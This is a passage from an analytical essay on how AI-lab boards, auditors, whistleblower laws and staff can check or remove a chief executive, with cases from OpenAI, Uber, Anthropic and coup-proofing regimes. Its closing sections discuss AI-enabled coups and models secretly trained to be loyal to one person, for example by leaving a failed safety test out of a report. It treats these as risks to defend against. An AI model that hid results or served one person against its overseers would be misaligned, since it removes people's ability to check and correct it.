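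These findings are compatible if overseers get better at noticing problems but less willing to report them. The invented figures below show how the two effects might combine.

| Time at the lab | Chance of noticing a hidden problem | Chance of reporting it once noticed | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Third year | 80% | 85% | 68% |
| Sixth year | 90% | 50% | 45% |

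Under these assumptions, a lab that replaced its evaluators every year would do worse than one that waited until at least the sixth year. Replacing part of the team at a time would make more sense, because newcomers could learn from people who know where the records are. Changing the individuals but keeping the same organization, as the audit partner rule does, also preserves some of this knowledge.

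The OpenAI pilots, at six weeks and four months, are short enough that evaluators knowing too little about the company is a bigger worry than their becoming loyal to it. Loyalty is the bigger risk when people move between labs and evaluators. Someone who joins METR from Anthropic, as Joe Benton did, knows better than any outsider where to look, but may have friends on the team being evaluated. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which reduce this risk but also limit how much inside knowledge an evaluator can bring.

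### Internal auditors who report to the board

A board can also use internal auditors, who check whether a company's ways of managing risk work. The company pays them, but they answer to the board, usually through its audit committee. They are already common in large companies, and Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that AI labs should have them too. He thinks they could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

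The accounting fraud at WorldCom, an American telecoms company, shows why internal audit's link to the board matters. In 2002 its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, and her team, working partly at night to avoid notice, found billions of dollars of ordinary costs that the company had recorded as investments. The chief financial officer, to whom Cooper partly reported, asked her to delay the audit. She went to the chair of the audit committee instead, and the board fired the chief financial officer that June. If Cooper had reported only to him, he could have delayed the audit for much longer.

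An auditor who can take a random sample from complete logs depends very little on a team's honesty. Suppose a team has 100 failed safety tests and hides five from the safety committee. If an auditor picks 20 of the 100 and asks for the matching reports, the chance of finding at least one hidden failure is about 68 percent, and with 45 it is about 95 percent. The team members' loyalty to one another doesn't change these odds, provided they can't edit the logs. They could still avoid detection by running a risky test informally first and logging it only if the model passed, so the auditor also needs to check the computing records for unlogged tests.

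Labs have been slow to adopt internal audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. The paper also scored "speak-up culture", meaning how far a policy commits the company to anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation.

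| Company | Speaking up | Internal audit | External audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 90% | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 25% | 0% | 50% | 90% |

Anthropic's policy lets staff report violations anonymously to the officer in charge of its safety rules. Reports about that officer go to a director. Anthropic also promises in the policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI had the opposite combination, with a strong board committee but few written protections for people reporting concerns to it. Most of the companies not in the table scored 10 percent or less on speaking up, although xAI scored 75 percent.

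Stelling and colleagues gave all 12 companies a score of zero on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic has since promised not to veto METR's reports, which partly addresses this, and OpenAI has expanded its policy on raising concerns, so both companies would probably score higher today. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company could score well for an excellent reporting policy even if nobody on some of its teams would use it.

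### Whistleblower law in California, Europe and Congress

Whistleblower laws give employees protections they can enforce, beyond the promises in an employer's written policy. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was written for frontier AI. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers many fields, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025 with support from both parties, but it has not become law.

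| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed US federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Staff, former staff, job applicants, contractors and shareholders, plus people who help them report | Employees and contractors, current and former |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
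| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | An internal channel or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances | Federal authorities, or someone in the company with power to act |
| Remedy | A court order against the retaliation, and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law, with the burden of proof on the employer | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

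In the invented case of the biological weapons test, all six testers would probably count as covered employees in California, since assessing that risk is their job, but an engineer on another team who only heard about it probably would not. SB 53 also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A tester might reasonably doubt whether three bad answers in forty amount to such a risk.

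The whistleblower has an easier argument if the company broke its own rules. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so employees may report a breach of the framework as a violation of the law. If the company promises in its framework that every such result will reach the safety committee, employees may report a hidden result whether or not the model is dangerous. But Stelling and colleagues found that companies often qualify their promises with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Vague wording therefore weakens the whistleblower's case as well as the framework, much as Segarra's case failed because she had relied on guidance.

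The federal bill would fill some of these gaps, since it covers contractors and dangers that are not illegal. SB 53 does more to keep directors informed. It requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone accused in them. A chief executive therefore could not legally keep a report from the board.

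### When the pressure comes from colleagues

These laws deal mainly with what an employer does, such as firing someone or cutting her pay. Colleagues can punish her in other ways, such as no longer asking her opinion, leaving her out of the group chat or finding somebody else to review their code. In a 2006 case about job discrimination, *Burlington Northern v. White*, the US Supreme Court held that retaliation must be serious enough to deter a reasonable worker from complaining, and noted that courts had not treated snubbing by co-workers as grounds for a claim.

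The EU directive goes further and lists ostracism as a form of retaliation. It also requires member states to penalize both companies and individuals that retaliate. But it is difficult to prove why colleagues have stopped inviting an employee to lunch, and a court can't make them trust her again, even if it awards her compensation.

The most important gap here is in anonymity. Keeping a reporter's name secret may not protect them if only a few people knew about the problem. If six people have seen a failed test and one of them wanted it hidden, that person has only five suspects, whereas if sixty have seen it, the reporter is much harder to identify. A lab can therefore protect reporters by letting more of its staff read test results, which also makes it more likely that someone with no loyalty to the team will notice a problem. Results about biological weapons can't go to everyone, but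 they could go to safety staff on several teams.

The narrow coverage of California's SB 53 is a more serious gap than it looks, because people who are nervous about reporting a friend often talk to another friend first. The EU directive protects a colleague who helps someone report, but SB 53 may not protect her unless safety is part of her job. If she has to stay out of it, the person with the concern is left alone with a team that wants them to keep quiet.

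A company can do some things that a law can't. When deciding the pay of an employee who reports a problem, it could leave out her teammates' reviews for a year, since resentful colleagues might review her harshly. It could also offer her a move to another team on the same terms, as long as she is free to refuse, because a forced transfer would look like a punishment. Team leads can also explain beforehand why reports matter, which seemed to make soldiers in Iraq more willing to report.

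A duty to report gives an employee an answer to colleagues who blame her for reporting a problem. If the rules require every member of the team to report a failed test within a day, she can truthfully say that she had no choice and that the others were risking their own jobs by staying silent. The duty will be more convincing if people know that an auditor samples the logs. Teammates who expect the auditor to find the failed test anyway have less to gain from her silence and less reason to resent her for reporting it.

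## Removing a leader and limiting a leader's power

Evaluators and auditors can give directors good reason to dismiss a chief executive, but a dismissal only lasts if enough people keep working under someone else. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had the legal right to remove Sam Altman, but their staff got the decision reversed within five days. In 2017, investors forced out Uber's founder as chief executive, and he never returned to the job, though many employees wanted him back.

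### What makes a dismissal hold

Travis Kalanick resigned from Uber in June 2017 after five large investors demanded it. They controlled about 40 percent of the votes, according to Mike Isaac of the New York Times, so they could not simply outvote him and his allies. More than 1,000 of Uber's roughly 14,000 employees signed a petition for his return.

Uber had no successor ready, and a committee of executives ran the company for two months. But staff already knew why investors wanted a change. Susan Fowler, a former engineer, had described sexual harassment at the company and managers' failure to act on it, and Uber had published an outside law firm's recommendations a week before Kalanick resigned. No competitor had promised jobs to everyone who wanted to follow him. He also agreed to go, so employees didn't have to choose between two people who both claimed to be in charge. One case can't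 show which of these differences from OpenAI mattered most, but it suggests that a board can manage without a successor if it has other advantages.

A ready successor would have helped OpenAI's directors, who went through two interim chief executives in three days. A board can choose an emergency successor every year and have her run the company for a few weeks while the chief executive is on leave. This shows staff that the work continues without him, and she gets to know the team leads whose cooperation she would need. However, the successor has a motive to bring the directors bad news about the chief executive. A chief executive who expects this may push for a weak candidate, so the directors need to choose the successor themselves and check what she tells them with other people.

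Evidence from ordinary workplaces suggests that a good explanation affects whether people stay. In 1990 the psychologist Jerald Greenberg described two factories whose owner temporarily cut pay by 15 percent. Managers at one explained the reasons at length and took questions, while those at the other made a short announcement. Theft and resignations rose more at the second factory, though other differences between the two may have contributed. Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 datasets in 1996 and found that people resented an unwelcome outcome less when they thought the process had been fair.

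Before a board votes, it could ask an outside lawyer to write up its reasons in a document for staff, using only allegations that the lawyer has confirmed with a second person. This takes weeks, during which the leader may find out and start organizing. It may also expose whoever complained. Directors can abuse the method by publishing a one-sided file that the accused has had no chance to answer.

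Staff will look to the leader's deputies for a cue, as they looked to Mira Murati in 2023, so directors have to decide how many deputies to consult before dismissing the leader. If each deputy has an independent 10 percent chance of warning the chief executive, a board that consults three has about a 73 percent chance of keeping its plan secret, and one that consults twelve has about a 28 percent chance. Regular private meetings between directors and deputies would help, because a conversation in the week of the dismissal would not stand out. But a board that acts only when the deputies agree has given them a veto, which ambitious deputies could use as leverage to remove a chief executive who was holding them to account.

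Researchers who follow a dismissed leader need computers to train models on. A board is therefore in a stronger position if it controls the company's computing contracts, bank accounts and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) whoever is chief executive. Yevgeny Prigozhin's fighters, by contrast, received the Russian state's money through him. A computing supplier can undo the board's advantage by hiring the departing staff itself, as Microsoft offered to do with OpenAI's staff. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Amazon and Google are among the partners who hold a class of Anthropic shares with almost no voting rights, but this doesn't prevent them from making a similar offer. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when it made its offer.

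Directors could ask such investors to promise not to recruit the company's staff as a group for 60 days after a change of leader. Competition authorities might object, since in 2010 the US Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other companies end their agreements not to recruit one another's employees. A chief executive can also misuse control of the accounts to lock out a safety team, and two or three directors can misuse it to lock out everyone else.

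Employment terms can also slow a mass exit. Long notice periods, shares that staff earn over several years and bans on joining a competitor make it harder to leave. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind has used bans of up to a year for some British staff, but California law voids most such bans. These terms also hold back people with good reasons to leave, including safety researchers who want to join an evaluator. By Hirschman's reasoning, managers can more easily ignore complaints from people who can't go anywhere else.

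A bonus for staying is less coercive. Paying OpenAI's 770 employees $250,000 each to stay for six months in 2023 would have cost about $193 million. Each bonus would have equaled roughly half a year of a typical equity package, so it might not have been enough for people who expected to lose much more from a missed share sale. An executive could also abuse such a bonus by paying it only to employees who stay silent.

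A chief executive who wants the board to have real power can promise staff in advance not to campaign against his own dismissal. No court would enforce the promise, but employees could hold him to it.

### Who could dismiss the chief executive now

After the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same thing could happen there. According to TIME, Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, told them it couldn't. Anthropic's current rules leave more room for such a conflict than his answer suggested.

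Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and designed it so that the trustees would have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects and removes four of the seven directors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* The seven founders elect the other three through a single share held by a company they own.

Under the October 2026 filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, the founders' share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other shareholder matters. Issuing new stock doesn't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. According to Lichtenberg, the share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company.

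A chief executive answers to the board, so four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei even if the three the founders elect objected. The trustees cannot dismiss him themselves and would have to elect directors who were willing to do so. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, under the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

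In October the directors elected by the trust had three votes instead of four, because one of their seats was empty. The other three directors had not been elected by the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) adds that under the charter in force early that month, before the listing, the chief executive broke ties on the board. Amodei, the chief executive, could therefore have kept his job with three of the six votes, unless he stood aside.

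Anthropic's staff could also decide the outcome. One of the trust's four directors is "designated". If the trust chooses this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of employees, according to a TechCrunch report that 凤凰网 summarized in Chinese. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that the committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described a plan to give employees stock with tie-breaking votes on some issues.

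Suppose the trustees want to dismiss Amodei and the three directors elected by the founders oppose it. The trust can freely replace three of its own directors, which gives it three votes out of seven. The designated director then has the deciding vote. If she sides with Amodei, the trustees could try to replace her, but the nominating committee could ask the staff to keep her. Employees loyal to Amodei could then save him by voting, without threatening to resign.

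A secret staff ballot could be fairer than an open letter because it would hide the running count that helped OpenAI's letter spread and would protect people who disagreed with their colleagues. But trustees might have evidence they can't share with thousands of employees, such as a complaint from someone who works closely with the chief executive, and they could lose the vote without it.

Shareholders are a less immediate threat to the trust. According to the same TechCrunch report, ending the trust takes 85 percent of ordinary shareholders, so slightly more than 15 percent can block it. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls the supermajority "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees and explains that the required percentage rises over time. The trustees elect their own successors, but the founders helped choose the first trustees.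 Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

OpenAI's rules are simpler. Since October 2025 its commercial arm has been a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of it but appoints and can remove every director. A majority of those directors could dismiss Altman, and if they refused, the foundation could replace them.

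But many people sit on both boards, so the foundation would partly be overruling its own members. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that directors on both boards would find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two people have more distance from the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the commercial board.

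Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's directors are not really more constrained than in 2023. They could make the same decision again, and staff could revolt again. Fried believes the first attempt made OpenAI less safe, because Altman stayed while the directors who cared about safety lost their seats. This is a good reason not to attempt a dismissal without preparation, but it doesn't mean a well-prepared one would also backfire.

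OpenAI's directors can also halt a model's release instead of dismissing a leader. They can do this through the Safety and Security Committee, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Staff would probably accept this more readily than a dismissal, since they would have to wait for a launch rather than work for someone new.

Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders combined. He holds shares with extra votes, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes, and in 2025 he controlled about 61 percent of the votes. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then replace them. A standoff like OpenAI's is unlikely at Meta because the board would know beforehand that it would lose.

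| Company | Who could dismiss the chief executive | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four of the seven directors | The designated director, with the staff's support in a vote, or staff who threatened to leave |
| OpenAI | A majority of the commercial board, which the foundation appoints | No shareholder by voting, but staff and investors by threatening to leave or withdraw support |
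| Meta | A majority of the board, on paper | Zuckerberg, by replacing the directors |

### How rulers guard against their own armies

A board could also try to keep any leader from gaining enough followers to defy it. Rulers who fear a coup have long tried to do the same with their generals. James Quinlivan's *Coup-proofing* (1999) describes how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria gave relatives and members of trusted communities the posts that mattered most in a coup. They also kept a second armed force alongside the regular army, and had several security agencies watch the army and one another. The second force only had to be able to hold off the units that could reach the capital quickly, not defeat the whole army. Other rulers rotate commanders so that no general keeps the same troops long enough to win their loyalty.

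A lab could move team leads between teams, fund a second research group that could keep the models running if the first walked out, and promote managers loyal to the board. But armies that use similar measures tend to fight worse. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge explains that rulers who fear coups promote loyal officers over able ones, restrict joint training and make commanders wait for orders from the top.

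Iraq is a useful case because the same ruler changed his methods. Saddam Hussein used many of these precautions early in his war with Iran. After Iraq lost the Faw peninsula in 1986, he promoted more capable officers in selected units, let those units train together and gave their commanders more freedom. In April 1988 these units retook the peninsula in less than two days. Iran was exhausted by then and Iraq used chemical weapons, so better organization was not the only cause.

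Rotating team leads would have another drawback. Union captains kept their men from deserting largely through daily contact, so a lab that often moved its team leads would weaken the ties that keep staff at the company as well as those that might turn them against its board.

These precautions can also fail to prevent coups. South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, gave a favorite general, Ton That Dinh, command of the troops around Saigon, and in November 1963 Dinh joined the coup in which Diem died. In Syria the president's brother, Rifaat al-Assad, led a force meant to protect the regime, and in 1984 he sent it into Damascus in a bid for power. Erica De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) found that a second force made coup attempts more likely to fail, but attempts became more likely in the year after a ruler created such a force. A board that announced a parallel research team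 might likewise provoke the confrontation it wanted to avoid.

A worse problem is that whoever controls appointments, usually the chief executive at a lab, can use the same methods. He could reassign a team lead who talks to directors, set up a second safety team whose conclusions he prefers, and promote his admirers. Outsiders might not be able to tell whether a reorganization protects him or the company. Directors can make this harder by requiring their approval before anyone reassigns or dismisses the people who run safety tests.

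### Rules that bind whoever is in charge

Directors can limit a leader without removing or even criticizing her if they set rules before a dispute begins. Suppose a lab forbids the launch of any model that gives usable help with a biological weapon in more than one test run in 100. In the invented case of the six testers, three of the forty runs failed, or 7.5 percent, so the lab could not launch the model. Nobody would have to accuse the head of research of anything, and staff who admired her could follow the rule without taking sides.

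How much such a rule limits a leader depends on the procedure for waiving it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The board's committee can stop the release, but only if it learns of the problem and chooses to act. In April 2025, OpenAI also added an exception to its safety framework that lets it loosen its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

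Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee of two directors the trust elected: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

The law closes only part of this gap. California's SB 53 binds a developer to its safety framework, but the developer can change the framework and then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. An executive with the authority to amend a rule could therefore do so, launch the model the next day and justify the change weeks later.

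A lab could limit waivers by requiring two people from different bodies to approve each one and by giving each an expiry date. Suppose a chief executive would wrongly approve 30 percent of requests and a director elected by the trust would wrongly approve 20 percent. If they judged independently, both would wrongly approve only 6 percent. If the chief executive also wrongly approved every request that the director did, both would wrongly approve 20 percent, and the second signature would add much less protection.

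Fixed rules also rule out some good exceptions. A new model may correct a dangerous fault in the old one, and a rule written around last year's tests may be a poor guide to this year's models. Current leaders can also use such rules to constrain their successors. Once the founders' share lapses, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, according to KSL. Replacing a majority through ordinary elections would then take two annual votes. This would slow a hostile buyer, but also shareholders trying to remove incompetent directors.

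### When AI can do the staff's work

So far, labs have needed their staff, which is why threats to leave have worked. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that leaders may stop needing other people's cooperation. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, who limit his power because they can refuse to help. If AI systems could do their work and obeyed only him, he would no longer have to persuade anyone. Davidson and colleagues mostly discuss seizing a state, but they count the heads of AI companies among those who might attempt it. They also warn that someone could secretly make a model loyal to one person.

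Anthropic's estimate suggests that labs still need their staff, but this could change quickly. In September 2026 the company estimated that its Claude models had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised that work and led the other 74 percent. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

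A simple calculation shows how much difference 26 percent makes. Suppose 3 percent of the staff remain after a walkout, about the share that would have been left at OpenAI if everyone who signed the 2023 letter had gone. Suppose also that they can take over any job, and that the lab once needed its whole staff to lead all the work. If AI leads a share *a* of the work, the remaining staff can work at 0.03 ÷ (1 − *a*) of the lab's full pace, up to 100 percent.

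| Share of work that AI leads | Pace of work with 3 percent of staff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 26% | 4% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 97% | 100% |

On these assumptions, staff had lost almost none of their leverage by August 2026. They had probably lost less than the table suggests, because people also have to supervise the work that AI leads. But most of the loss would come late, so a board that waited to plan for it until AI led 90 percent of the work might have very little time left, especially if the share kept rising as fast as it did between February and August.

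Automation could help either side in a dispute over a dismissal. If AI had been able to run most of OpenAI in 2023, the directors could have dismissed Altman and continued with a few dozen people, as long as they controlled the computers and the models. If Altman had controlled the computers and the models, he could have ignored both the directors and the staff. He would also have had fewer employees who might resist him. An engineer who is told to leave a failed test out of a report can refuse or tell the safety committee, but a model trained to obey one person might leave it out.

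Davidson and colleagues propose training models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, having outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties, and giving several groups access to the most powerful capabilities. Whoever controls training could later remove the refusals, so the outside checks would have to be repeated after each new round of training.

Directors can also test now whether they could carry out the chief executive's dismissal on their own. They could ask a small group that reports to them to run the company's computers and models for a week without his accounts or permission. If the group can't do it, the directors would need help from his own staff.
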